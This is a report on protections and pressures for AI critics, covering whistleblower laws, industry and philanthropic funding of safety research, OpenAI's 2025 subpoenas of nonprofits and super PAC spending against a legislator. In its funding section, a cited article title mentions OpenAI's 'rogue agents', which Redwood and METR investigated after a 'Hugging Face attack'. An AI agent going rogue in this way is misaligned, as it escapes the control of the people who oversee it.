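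Their argument about money is less convincing in its details. They cite a self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity, and warn that courts might not count unvested shares as back pay. They add that a remedy covering 20 to 30 per cent of the real loss would be inadequate. By their figures, an engineer dismissed for a year would lose between $240,000 and $312,000 in cash. Doubling that gives her $480,000 to $624,000, close to everything she lost. The remedy falls far short only if she also forfeits a large earlier award, or if the shares rise steeply while she waits. Both are common enough at these companies to make the amendment worthwhile.

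Employees on work visas may have to leave the country before they can sue. Someone who loses a job while on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the United States. Under the bill, she could not go to court until the Labor Department had been given 180 days to act on her complaint. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work while the complaint is pending.

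They also point out that the bill would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a protected report but not from writing one. An employee who is frightened by the contract and has no lawyer may never find out that part of it is void. The SEC's rule addresses this by penalising companies for the contract itself. The bill's omission is odd, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives the chilling effect of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for passing it.

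Finally, the bill would help employees tell regulators about risks, but it would not protect anyone who goes to the press or the public. Chris Coons, its leading Democratic sponsor, said in a 2025 statement that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than "regulators, independent researchers, and the public". Gitau and colleagues suggest rules like Europe's, which would allow public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. They call such rules unprecedented in the United States, which is true of most private-sector law but overlooks government employees. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from long flights.

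Companies could object, as they could to the last principle of the "Right to Warn" letter, that the employee herself would decide when to reveal a secret. The European and British conditions partly address this objection because an employee who judges badly loses her protection.

### Stalled in Congress

A year after Grassley introduced the bill, the last action recorded by the tracking service BillTrack50 was its referral to committee. Twenty-two organisations had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment added contractors, although S.1792 already covered independent contractors.

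In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass S.1792 by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's bills that week before they left to campaign. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500, which did not report who, if anyone, had objected.

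A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page draft in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues rate Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals and count the draft as a step forward only "to an extent". Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill.

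The larger draft could both add and remove protections for employees in California. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft, since split into eleven bills, would have overridden for three years state laws on how developers build models. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If those rules had no equivalent of the whistleblower chapter in California's law, SB 53, staff could lose rights they have today. That risk has since shrunk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the part on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, in November so that it would override only weaker state laws.

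On 1 December Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, and the debate over AI in it was mostly about chip sales to China. S.1792 lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Senate where Lau and colleagues count 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. Four of the bill's seven sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority would not necessarily hurt it.

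### Three acts under five laws

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company reasonably believes that a new model is dangerous. She might report it to a government agency, criticise her employer on social media using only public facts, or send the model's internal design to a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The table shows when each law would protect her from retaliation.

| Law | Reports the model to an agency | Criticises her employer on social media | Sends the design to a nonprofit |
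|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Yes, if she tells the SEC that the company may have misled investors | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if her job includes managing such risks and the danger is catastrophic or the company broke the act | No | No |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company breached the AI Act | Only if she reveals a breach, and the authorities failed to act or the danger is pressing | Only on the same conditions, and only what is needed to reveal the breach |
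| Britain's 1998 act | Yes, if someone's safety is likely to be at risk and the agency is on the official list | Only if she discloses information, and under strict conditions | Only under the same strict conditions |
| S.1792 (not law) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company responded badly | No | No |

Other laws help a little with the middle column. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, including in public. It fits AI risk poorly, because an engineer who posts that her company's model threatens the public is attacking the company's product. In a 1953 case about the broadcaster Jefferson Standard, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

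California's labour code may help more. It bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activity, and the state's supreme court has interpreted "political activity" to include championing a cause. An employee who signed the July 2026 letter petitioning the US government could argue that the law protects her. It would probably not protect a post that said only that her managers were careless.

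The right-hand column shows where the law most hinders safety researchers, who often want an outside expert's opinion before they accuse anyone. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't extend to disclosures to a nonprofit's researchers. An engineer who wants advice about a design is therefore much safer legally talking to a lawyer, who must also keep the conversation confidential.

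Support organisations can help insiders find and pay for a lawyer. AIWI refers insiders to specialist lawyers, some of whom work without charge, and offers grants towards insiders' legal defence. Its Third Opinion service is for questions that reveal no confidential information, so an engineer can ask whether a kind of test result is alarming but should not attach the result. None of these organisations can make a disclosure lawful, and telling one of them a secret is no safer legally than telling any other nonprofit.

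### What companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than the law in some respects. After the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy that offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer responsible for it, and to let complaints about that officer go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses against people who raise safety concerns in public, a protection that no American statute in the table provides.

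Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, publish codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, as large listed companies generally do. These codes mainly cover issues such as bribery, harassment and conflicts of interest, and it is unclear from them whether a lawful but dangerous model counts as misconduct.

AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in full. Published policies let applicants compare employers before accepting a job, and let a worried employee show the rules to a lawyer without first looking them up on a company network that records her visit. To judge how a policy works in practice, outsiders would also need to know how many concerns staff raised, how long the company took to answer, and what happened to the people who raised them.

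An employee would find it hard to enforce a promise her company had broken. California courts sometimes treat an employer's written policies as part of the contract, but employers usually state that the policies create no contractual rights and that employment remains at will. The company can also rewrite its policy at any time. She could instead sue for dismissal contrary to public policy, but California judges require such a claim to rest on a constitutional provision, statute or regulation, and the danger she warned about may not violate any.

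SB 53 makes part of these promises compulsory. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give employees covered by the law an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must send monthly updates to each person who uses it and report the concerns to officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee can ask a court to enforce these requirements, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins.

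The act could also give the voluntary promises some force. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation when one of these developers fails to follow its own published safety framework. If a company included its promise not to punish critics in that framework, it could arguably be fined each time it broke the promise. One million dollars is a small sum for such a company, but a state official would have a reason to demand the records of a dismissal, which the dismissed employee usually cannot get without suing.

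## Does funding shape what academics and nonprofits say?

Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation by their employers. A professor who criticises a frontier AI company that funds her work usually has no legal claim if it doesn't renew her grant, because it never owed her another one. A nonprofit that loses a donor is in the same position. Neither has signed an employee's contract, but both may depend on money from AI companies or from people those companies made rich.

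### What outsiders depend on

Companies give professors research grants, pay for some students' doctorates and sponsor conferences. Some professors split their time between a university and a company, as Geoffrey Hinton did for much of his decade at Google.

Computing power is harder to replace than a grant. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported in *Science* that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They used size as a rough measure of what a model can do. Large training runs also need engineers to handle hardware failures, and few university groups employ them.

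Companies also attract AI researchers. Almost 70 per cent of AI PhDs went to work for companies in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004, according to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, which quotes the *Financial Times* on the research. A student who expects to work for a frontier company has a reason not to criticise it, and her supervisor may also avoid criticising it for her sake.

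Anyone can buy access to a released model, but the company's terms of use may forbid the tests a critic wants to run. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. They wrote that some researchers feared losing their accounts.

### How many academics take industry money

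Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They listed the research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many professors disclosed too little about their funding to be classified. The last column below shows the lowest and highest possible results, assuming that none or all of those professors had taken industry money.

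| Professors | Number | Funded by industry, among those with known funding | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% (77 of 149) | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 58% (48 of 83) | 36–74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 58% (19 of 33) | 39–71% |

If scholarships, internships and past jobs also count, the share among professors who have written on AI ethics rises to 97 per cent (32 of 33), but a summer internship 15 years ago then counts the same as a large current grant. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had direct funding than other AI professors, which suggests that companies were paying for AI research in general rather than singling out potential critics.

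Abdalla and Abdalla also examined 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that ten (59 per cent) had an author with past or present financial ties to these companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) overstates the scope of this finding by citing the 59 per cent as a share of papers in "top AI journals".

In their own, much larger study, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues examined the funding acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while governments and nonprofits funded 51 per cent. The industry share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent by 2022.

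The two studies are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. A professor who writes a hundred papers over a career and takes one Google award may count as funded even though 99 of her papers are not. Acknowledgements also omit some support, such as free computing. About 12 per cent of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with public or nonprofit funding, but this may be because companies choose researchers who were already successful.

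Neither study examined whether funded researchers were kinder to their funders. Both use data from before the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they provide little evidence of how dependent academics are on their funders now.

### Whittaker's argument

Industry capture occurs when researchers or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to examine. Meredith Whittaker argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that this was happening to academic AI research.

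She starts from the claim that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from scientific breakthroughs. This is overstated, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new technique in 2017. But Google researchers invented it, and much of its value came from how well it used extra computing power, so the exception only slightly weakens her argument.

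Whittaker then argues that because a few companies own these resources, anyone who wants to study modern AI depends on them. *Science*'s figures support her on building large models, but studying them can be cheaper. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone could download, and Abdalla and Abdalla needed only a web browser. However, an academic who wants to know how a company trained an unreleased model still has to ask the company. In later posts, Whittaker wrote that academics can either pay full price for computing or get a discount by attaching themselves to a large technology company.

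She then argues that dependence gives companies influence over universities. Abdalla and Abdalla cite Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry and has stayed largely quiet about the ethical problems its funders cause. They concede the silence may have other causes.

Whittaker argues that companies use this influence against their critics, much as the US military did with scientists during the Cold War. She says they also fund and promote their weakest critics, who treat discrimination as a flaw in the code and don't question the industry's power. Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru fits her claim that companies punish dissent, but Gebru was an employee, not an outside researcher who depended on Google's funding.

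The best-known case involving outsiders concerned monopoly, not AI. In 2017 Barry Lynn, who led a team at the think tank New America, praised the European Union for fining Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Within two months, the think tank told Lynn's whole team to leave. Its president said this was because Lynn had not been open with colleagues, and Google denied any part in the decision. The timing looks suspicious, though the president's explanation could be true. As with the dismissals at Google and OpenAI, the public lacks the records that would settle the question.

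Whittaker concludes that the public and policymakers are losing knowledge about how AI harms society. Nur Ahmed told the *Financial Times* that many researchers his team interviewed had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete. That is some evidence for Whittaker's point about missing research, but not for her point about silencing. Her argument is strongest as an account of dependence. It is much harder to show that companies deliberately exploit that dependence, and Abdalla and Abdalla decline to claim that they do. The tobacco industry's intentions became clear only when lawsuits forced it to release its files.

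### Changing conclusions, choosing people and steering topics

Funding could affect research in several ways that call for different remedies. The obvious fear is that a grant changes a researcher's conclusions. In medicine, conclusions do differ by funder. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) compared 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 94 per cent of those by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13 per cent of the rest.

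But the tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner used a mathematical model to show that a company can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone, by funding more work from researchers whose methods already suit it. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper a year on a company's safety plan, and half of them think the plan is adequate. If a donor funds 20 of the satisfied researchers so that each can publish three papers a year, the satisfied half publishes 90 papers and the critical half 50. Now 64 per cent of the papers support the plan, although no researcher has changed their mind.

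Money can also steer researchers towards some topics and away from others. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the tobacco industry's research council funded a lot of sound science, much of it on the basic biology of cancer, while its lawyers refused proposals that assumed smoking was dangerous. The body of research could be misleading even if every funded paper was accurate.

In AI, the evidence is strongest for steering, because funders openly announce which topics they want. Selection is very likely, since donors look for people whose work they value. There is no good evidence that grants change individual researchers' conclusions about AI risk. A funder could help test this by releasing its list of applicants. Someone could then compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them, and check whether the two groups' views of the funder's friends diverged afterwards.

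### The largest donor

Philanthropy lets researchers avoid taking money from AI companies, but most philanthropic money for work on existential risk comes from one source, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. It began funding AI safety in 2015. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger credits it with having "jumpstarted the field" and reports that its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

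Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, including policy and training, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. That was 72 per cent of the roughly $554 million given by the eight funders with figures for that year. The digest's figures are often guesses, and it counts some money twice and leaves out government funding.

The bulletin's forecast that Coefficient will give AI safety $1 billion in 2026 looks too high. Coefficient plans to give away $2 billion in total, about half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The rest also has to pay for animal welfare, housing policy and many other causes.

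In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected to do more good through the partnership than through the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Karnofsky has since married Daniela and now works at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient is its main funder.

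Four of Anthropic's early investors also support much of the research on AI risk. When the company raised its first $124 million in 2021, the investors it named included Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. They are behind four of the funders in the bulletin: Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic itself. These four funders gave about 86 per cent of the 2025 total. Some of the investors may have sold or given away their shares since, and an investment does not dictate what a donor supports. Tallinn says his priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone.

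### Donations from company staff

Much more money may soon come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer valued these pledges at $37.8 billion when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. By June 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so the pledges would be worth about $96 billion if the founders' stakes had not shrunk. The pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as malaria.

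Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

Nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. That rule would allow a donation from an ordinary Anthropic engineer, but METR says it is stricter in practice and has turned donors down. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from company staff.

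These policies work only if a nonprofit knows where its money comes from. An Anthropic employee can give to a fund that pools many donors' money, and the fund can then give to an evaluator that would have refused a donation directly from her.

TNW also warns that if AI shares fall, so will the budget for scrutinising AI companies. But for a nonprofit funded by shareholders, keeping its donors' goodwill matters far more than any effect its own report might have on the share price. Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year and gets half of it from people who hold Anthropic shares. If its report cut the share price by 5 per cent and the donors reduced their gifts in proportion, it would lose $500,000. If the report offended all of those donors, it could lose $10 million.

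### Does this money exaggerate one danger?

Researchers who work on present-day harms often say rich donors have made extinction look like the main problem with AI. Some people who fear extinction accuse the same donors of favouring the response to it that AI companies prefer.

The funding has increased the number of people who work on existential risk. Coefficient pays for training as well as research. One programme it supports, MATS, takes around 100 researchers at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. Journalists and officials looking for AI experts will find more in a field with such a programme than in one without, regardless of which field studies the greater danger.

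But the donors did not invent the concern, which many respondents to the newer AI Impacts survey share, although most of them do not work on safety. AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy, which makes this evidence slightly less independent. The grants could have influenced the choice of questions, but they are unlikely to have affected how more than a thousand researchers answered them.

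Critics who say funders favour the AI companies mostly object to how funders choose whom to support. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's staff will tend to fund evaluations and research that the company can use, while groups that want the company to stop will get little. The post argues that this can happen without anyone giving instructions ("Nobody needs to make a phone call"). Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, goes further and says Coefficient refuses to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Funders reject most applicants for ordinary reasons, and she has not shown that Anthropic's interests were the reason in her case.

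The post makes predictions that can test its argument. It predicts that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40 per cent of funding for safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. It also predicts that METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, but this is a poor test, because METR turns down some of the money in question and would probably grow more slowly even if no donor wanted to punish it.

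Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it holds "a concentrated share" of the funding, and it asks other donors to correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want no single donor to supply more than half their budget, and Coefficient has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to help with this. It also says that philanthropists spend about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety. That comparison answers the charge of excessive funding only for someone who already thinks the two dangers are comparable, and the critics dispute that they are.

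Berger denies that Coefficient Giving works for Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He argues that philanthropy can act before governments are ready, and that companies should not regulate themselves. His best example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped start and granted $36.6 million in November 2025. Eight months later, Redwood had staff with the skills to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, and no government body did that work.

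Redwood and METR contradicted OpenAI's account of the attack, so philanthropic money did not stop them from challenging that company. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, and a better test of Coefficient's grantees is whether they criticise Anthropic. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote publicly that Anthropic had quietly weakened a security requirement days before it was due to apply. Coefficient gave Redwood the large grant six months later. This is only one case, and Greenblatt was not asking Anthropic to shut down, but it is evidence against the idea that Coefficient punishes any criticism of the company.

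Grantees may still censor themselves. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He wants new donors to build rival funds of similar size, but describes drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new funds might hire them from existing ones and keep the same outlook. With more independent donors, a harmful project is also more likely to find one willing to fund it. Lewars, who advises wealthy donors and runs his own fund, acknowledges that he would gain if they took his advice.

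### Three outsiders compared

Suppose a tenured professor, an evaluator at a nonprofit and an independent critic each believe that a frontier AI company misreported a safety test.

| | University professor | Nonprofit evaluator | Independent critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | University salary | Donations | Subscribers, books or small donations |
| What the company could withdraw | Grants, cheap computing, a joint appointment, jobs for her students | Access to models, records and staff | Very little |
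| What others could withdraw | Public grants, invitations | Large gifts from donors close to the company | Readers and small donors |
| What she keeps | Her job | Other companies' access, if they still trust her | Her platform |
| Likely evidence | Tests of released models | Internal records, which she may not be free to publish | Public documents and leaks |

A tenured professor has the safest salary, but tenure protects little else. If she spends half her week working for an AI company, she could lose half her income by criticizing it. A junior colleague without tenure has more to fear, because she needs grants and publications to keep her job.

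The evaluator is the person most likely to be able to prove the charge. But if she publishes and the company ends the arrangement, her organisation loses the evidence it needs for its next report. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted a similar fear. Her donors could also discourage her from reporting that the danger is small, since people who give because they fear extinction may lose interest in an organisation that reaches that conclusion.

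An independent critic can publish immediately, but her only evidence may be inconsistencies in the company's own statements. She also has to keep her audience. If her subscribers came for attacks on AI companies, she would risk losing them by writing that one of those companies had behaved well. A critic known for dismissing AI would run the same risk by admitting that a model was dangerous.

A professor can limit her exposure by turning down a joint appointment and sending her students to a range of employers. An evaluator can work with several companies, so no single one can shut it down. A second donor is harder to find. Lewars observes that many of Coefficient's grantees have no other funder large enough to take over most of their budget.

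## Have companies used courts and political money against outside critics?

A frontier AI company can take little away from critics who don't depend on its money or records. But it can use a lawsuit to demand their private documents, as OpenAI did in 2025. Its executives and investors can also pay for advertisements against politicians who agree with the critics, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund such advertisements.

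### The subpoenas of August 2025

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024 over its plan to change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business. OpenAI countersued in April 2025. According to a Reuters report carried by TRT World, OpenAI accused Musk of trying to harm it through press statements, legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets", and a federal judge ruled in August that he had to face the countersuit's claims. The countersuit gave OpenAI a legal reason to look for evidence that Musk was also behind its other opponents.

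*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that a man brought legal documents to Tyler Johnston's home on the evening of 19 August. Johnston was the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed. The same month, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, to Nathan Calvin as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff that was campaigning for SB 53, a California AI safety bill that the legislature was still debating.

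OpenAI subpoenaed both organisations and the two men, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). NBC News later counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, and Landymore repeats that figure in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests it had made to Calvin, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribes them. Six concerned Musk, his associates or his offer to buy OpenAI. For example, the company wanted any record of donations from Musk or of his part in founding Encode. The other three did not depend on any link to him:

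- the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

Calvin said the subpoena covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that current OpenAI staff had probably also spoken to Encode about SB 53, which protects whistleblowers. OpenAI could therefore have learned, without subpoenaing its employees, which of them were talking to its critics.

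Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53. He said OpenAI was, in practice, asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about its restructuring.

### Kwon's defence and Achiam's doubts

Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing it. He said lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the firm delivering the papers had called Calvin in advance. He also said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53.

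Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held shares in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The question was reasonable, since several of the largest donors to AI safety work invested early in Anthropic. But the lawsuit was about Musk, and a donor's shares in Anthropic would not have proved anything about him.

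OpenAI had very little evidence for some of its suspicions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and another group, CANI, because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly owners had named the company after the street's former name.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, disputed Kwon's account. He wrote that Encode's brief did include information about its funding, and that filing a "friend of the court" brief does not make a group a party to the case. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one. The Midas Project and two other subpoenaed groups had filed nothing, but all three had campaigned against the restructuring. Page is not neutral, because he had worked with several of these groups, but anyone can check most of these points in the court record.

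Kwon answered that some groups, including The Midas Project, had "suddenly" formed after Musk sued. Johnston replied in October 2025 that his group was 19 months old, had never taken money from Musk, and had criticised Musk's company xAI more harshly than OpenAI. The group was therefore founded around March 2024, shortly after Musk's first lawsuit. Kwon was roughly right about the timing, but he offered no other evidence of a connection to Musk.

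Kwon's claim about SB 53 is true only in a narrow sense. OpenAI had asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company on X under his own name, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him using public information. He warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and recalled that OpenAI had quickly corrected itself when its exit agreements became public. This time, however, Kwon defended the company's conduct twice.

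### Ordinary evidence gathering or intimidation?

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence before the trial, including from people outside the case, called non-parties. A lawyer can subpoena a non-party without first asking a judge. Federal rules require the material to be relevant to a claim or defence and the burden of producing it to be reasonable. If the non-party objects in writing, the side that wants the documents has to ask a judge to order their release.

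Political groups have extra protection against forced disclosure. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force a civil rights organisation to reveal its members, because exposure would discourage people from joining. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a case about California's ban on same-sex marriage, the federal appeals court for the western states applied similar reasoning to private lawsuits. It held that anyone who wants a campaign's internal messages must show that the messages are highly relevant and must tailor the request carefully.

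OpenAI's request for records of Musk's donations fits these rules fairly well, because evidence that he had paid Encode to attack OpenAI would have supported the countersuit. The request for everything on SB 53 fits them badly, since a separate request already covered any coordination with Musk in Encode's lobbying about OpenAI. The SB 53 request mostly added documents that had nothing to do with him. Lawyers do write overlapping requests out of habit, but Kwon's point that critics were fixating on the word "all" does not answer this objection.

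Encode refused to hand anything over. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to its objection, while Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge postponed further inquiries into Musk's bid and Meta's possible role in it in late August. The order did not address the nonprofits' subpoenas. By 10 October, Kwon had written that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. OpenAI completed its restructuring that month and later won against Musk at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

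If OpenAI had badly wanted the documents, it would probably have asked a judge to order their release. It may have made an excessive opening demand and lost interest, or it may have got what it wanted by frightening people. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years without seeing a company behave like this, but he still thought it plausible that aggressive lawyers had acted with little supervision. The requests went well beyond what the case needed, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI's leaders planned them as intimidation. Because Kwon defended the requests, the company is responsible for them whether or not its leaders planned them.

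Even a subpoena that nobody enforces can harm a small group. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover his organisation after reading about the subpoena in the news, though the publicity also brought him supporters. OpenAI also subpoenaed Meta, which was not a party either but has lawyers on staff for this kind of work. According to Fortune (2025), Meta argued in court that its communications had little relevance and that OpenAI should ask the people who had joined Musk's bid.

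### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the same month as the subpoenas. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group supports light national regulation of AI in place of separate state laws. Its donors include Brockman and his wife, Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Press reports do not name OpenAI itself as a donor.

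Leading the Future says its network raised $125 million in 2025. Its main committee reported $50.3 million of that directly to the Federal Election Commission (hrnews1, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The network has one affiliate for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI that can run issue ads without naming its donors. Kwon had objected to the same kind of donor secrecy at Encode.

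The network's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. He was seeking the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, spent over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026. Micah Lasher, another assembly member, led him 39 per cent to 35 with 85 per cent of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In his concession speech, quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Bores said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had "decided they wanted to make me an example".

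It is hard to tell whether the advertisements caused Bores's defeat. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, and the crowded field included a member of the Kennedy family. AI groups also spent more supporting Bores than opposing him. After the attacks began, groups linked to Anthropic spent $15 million on his behalf, according to the final count in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

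### Money from the other side

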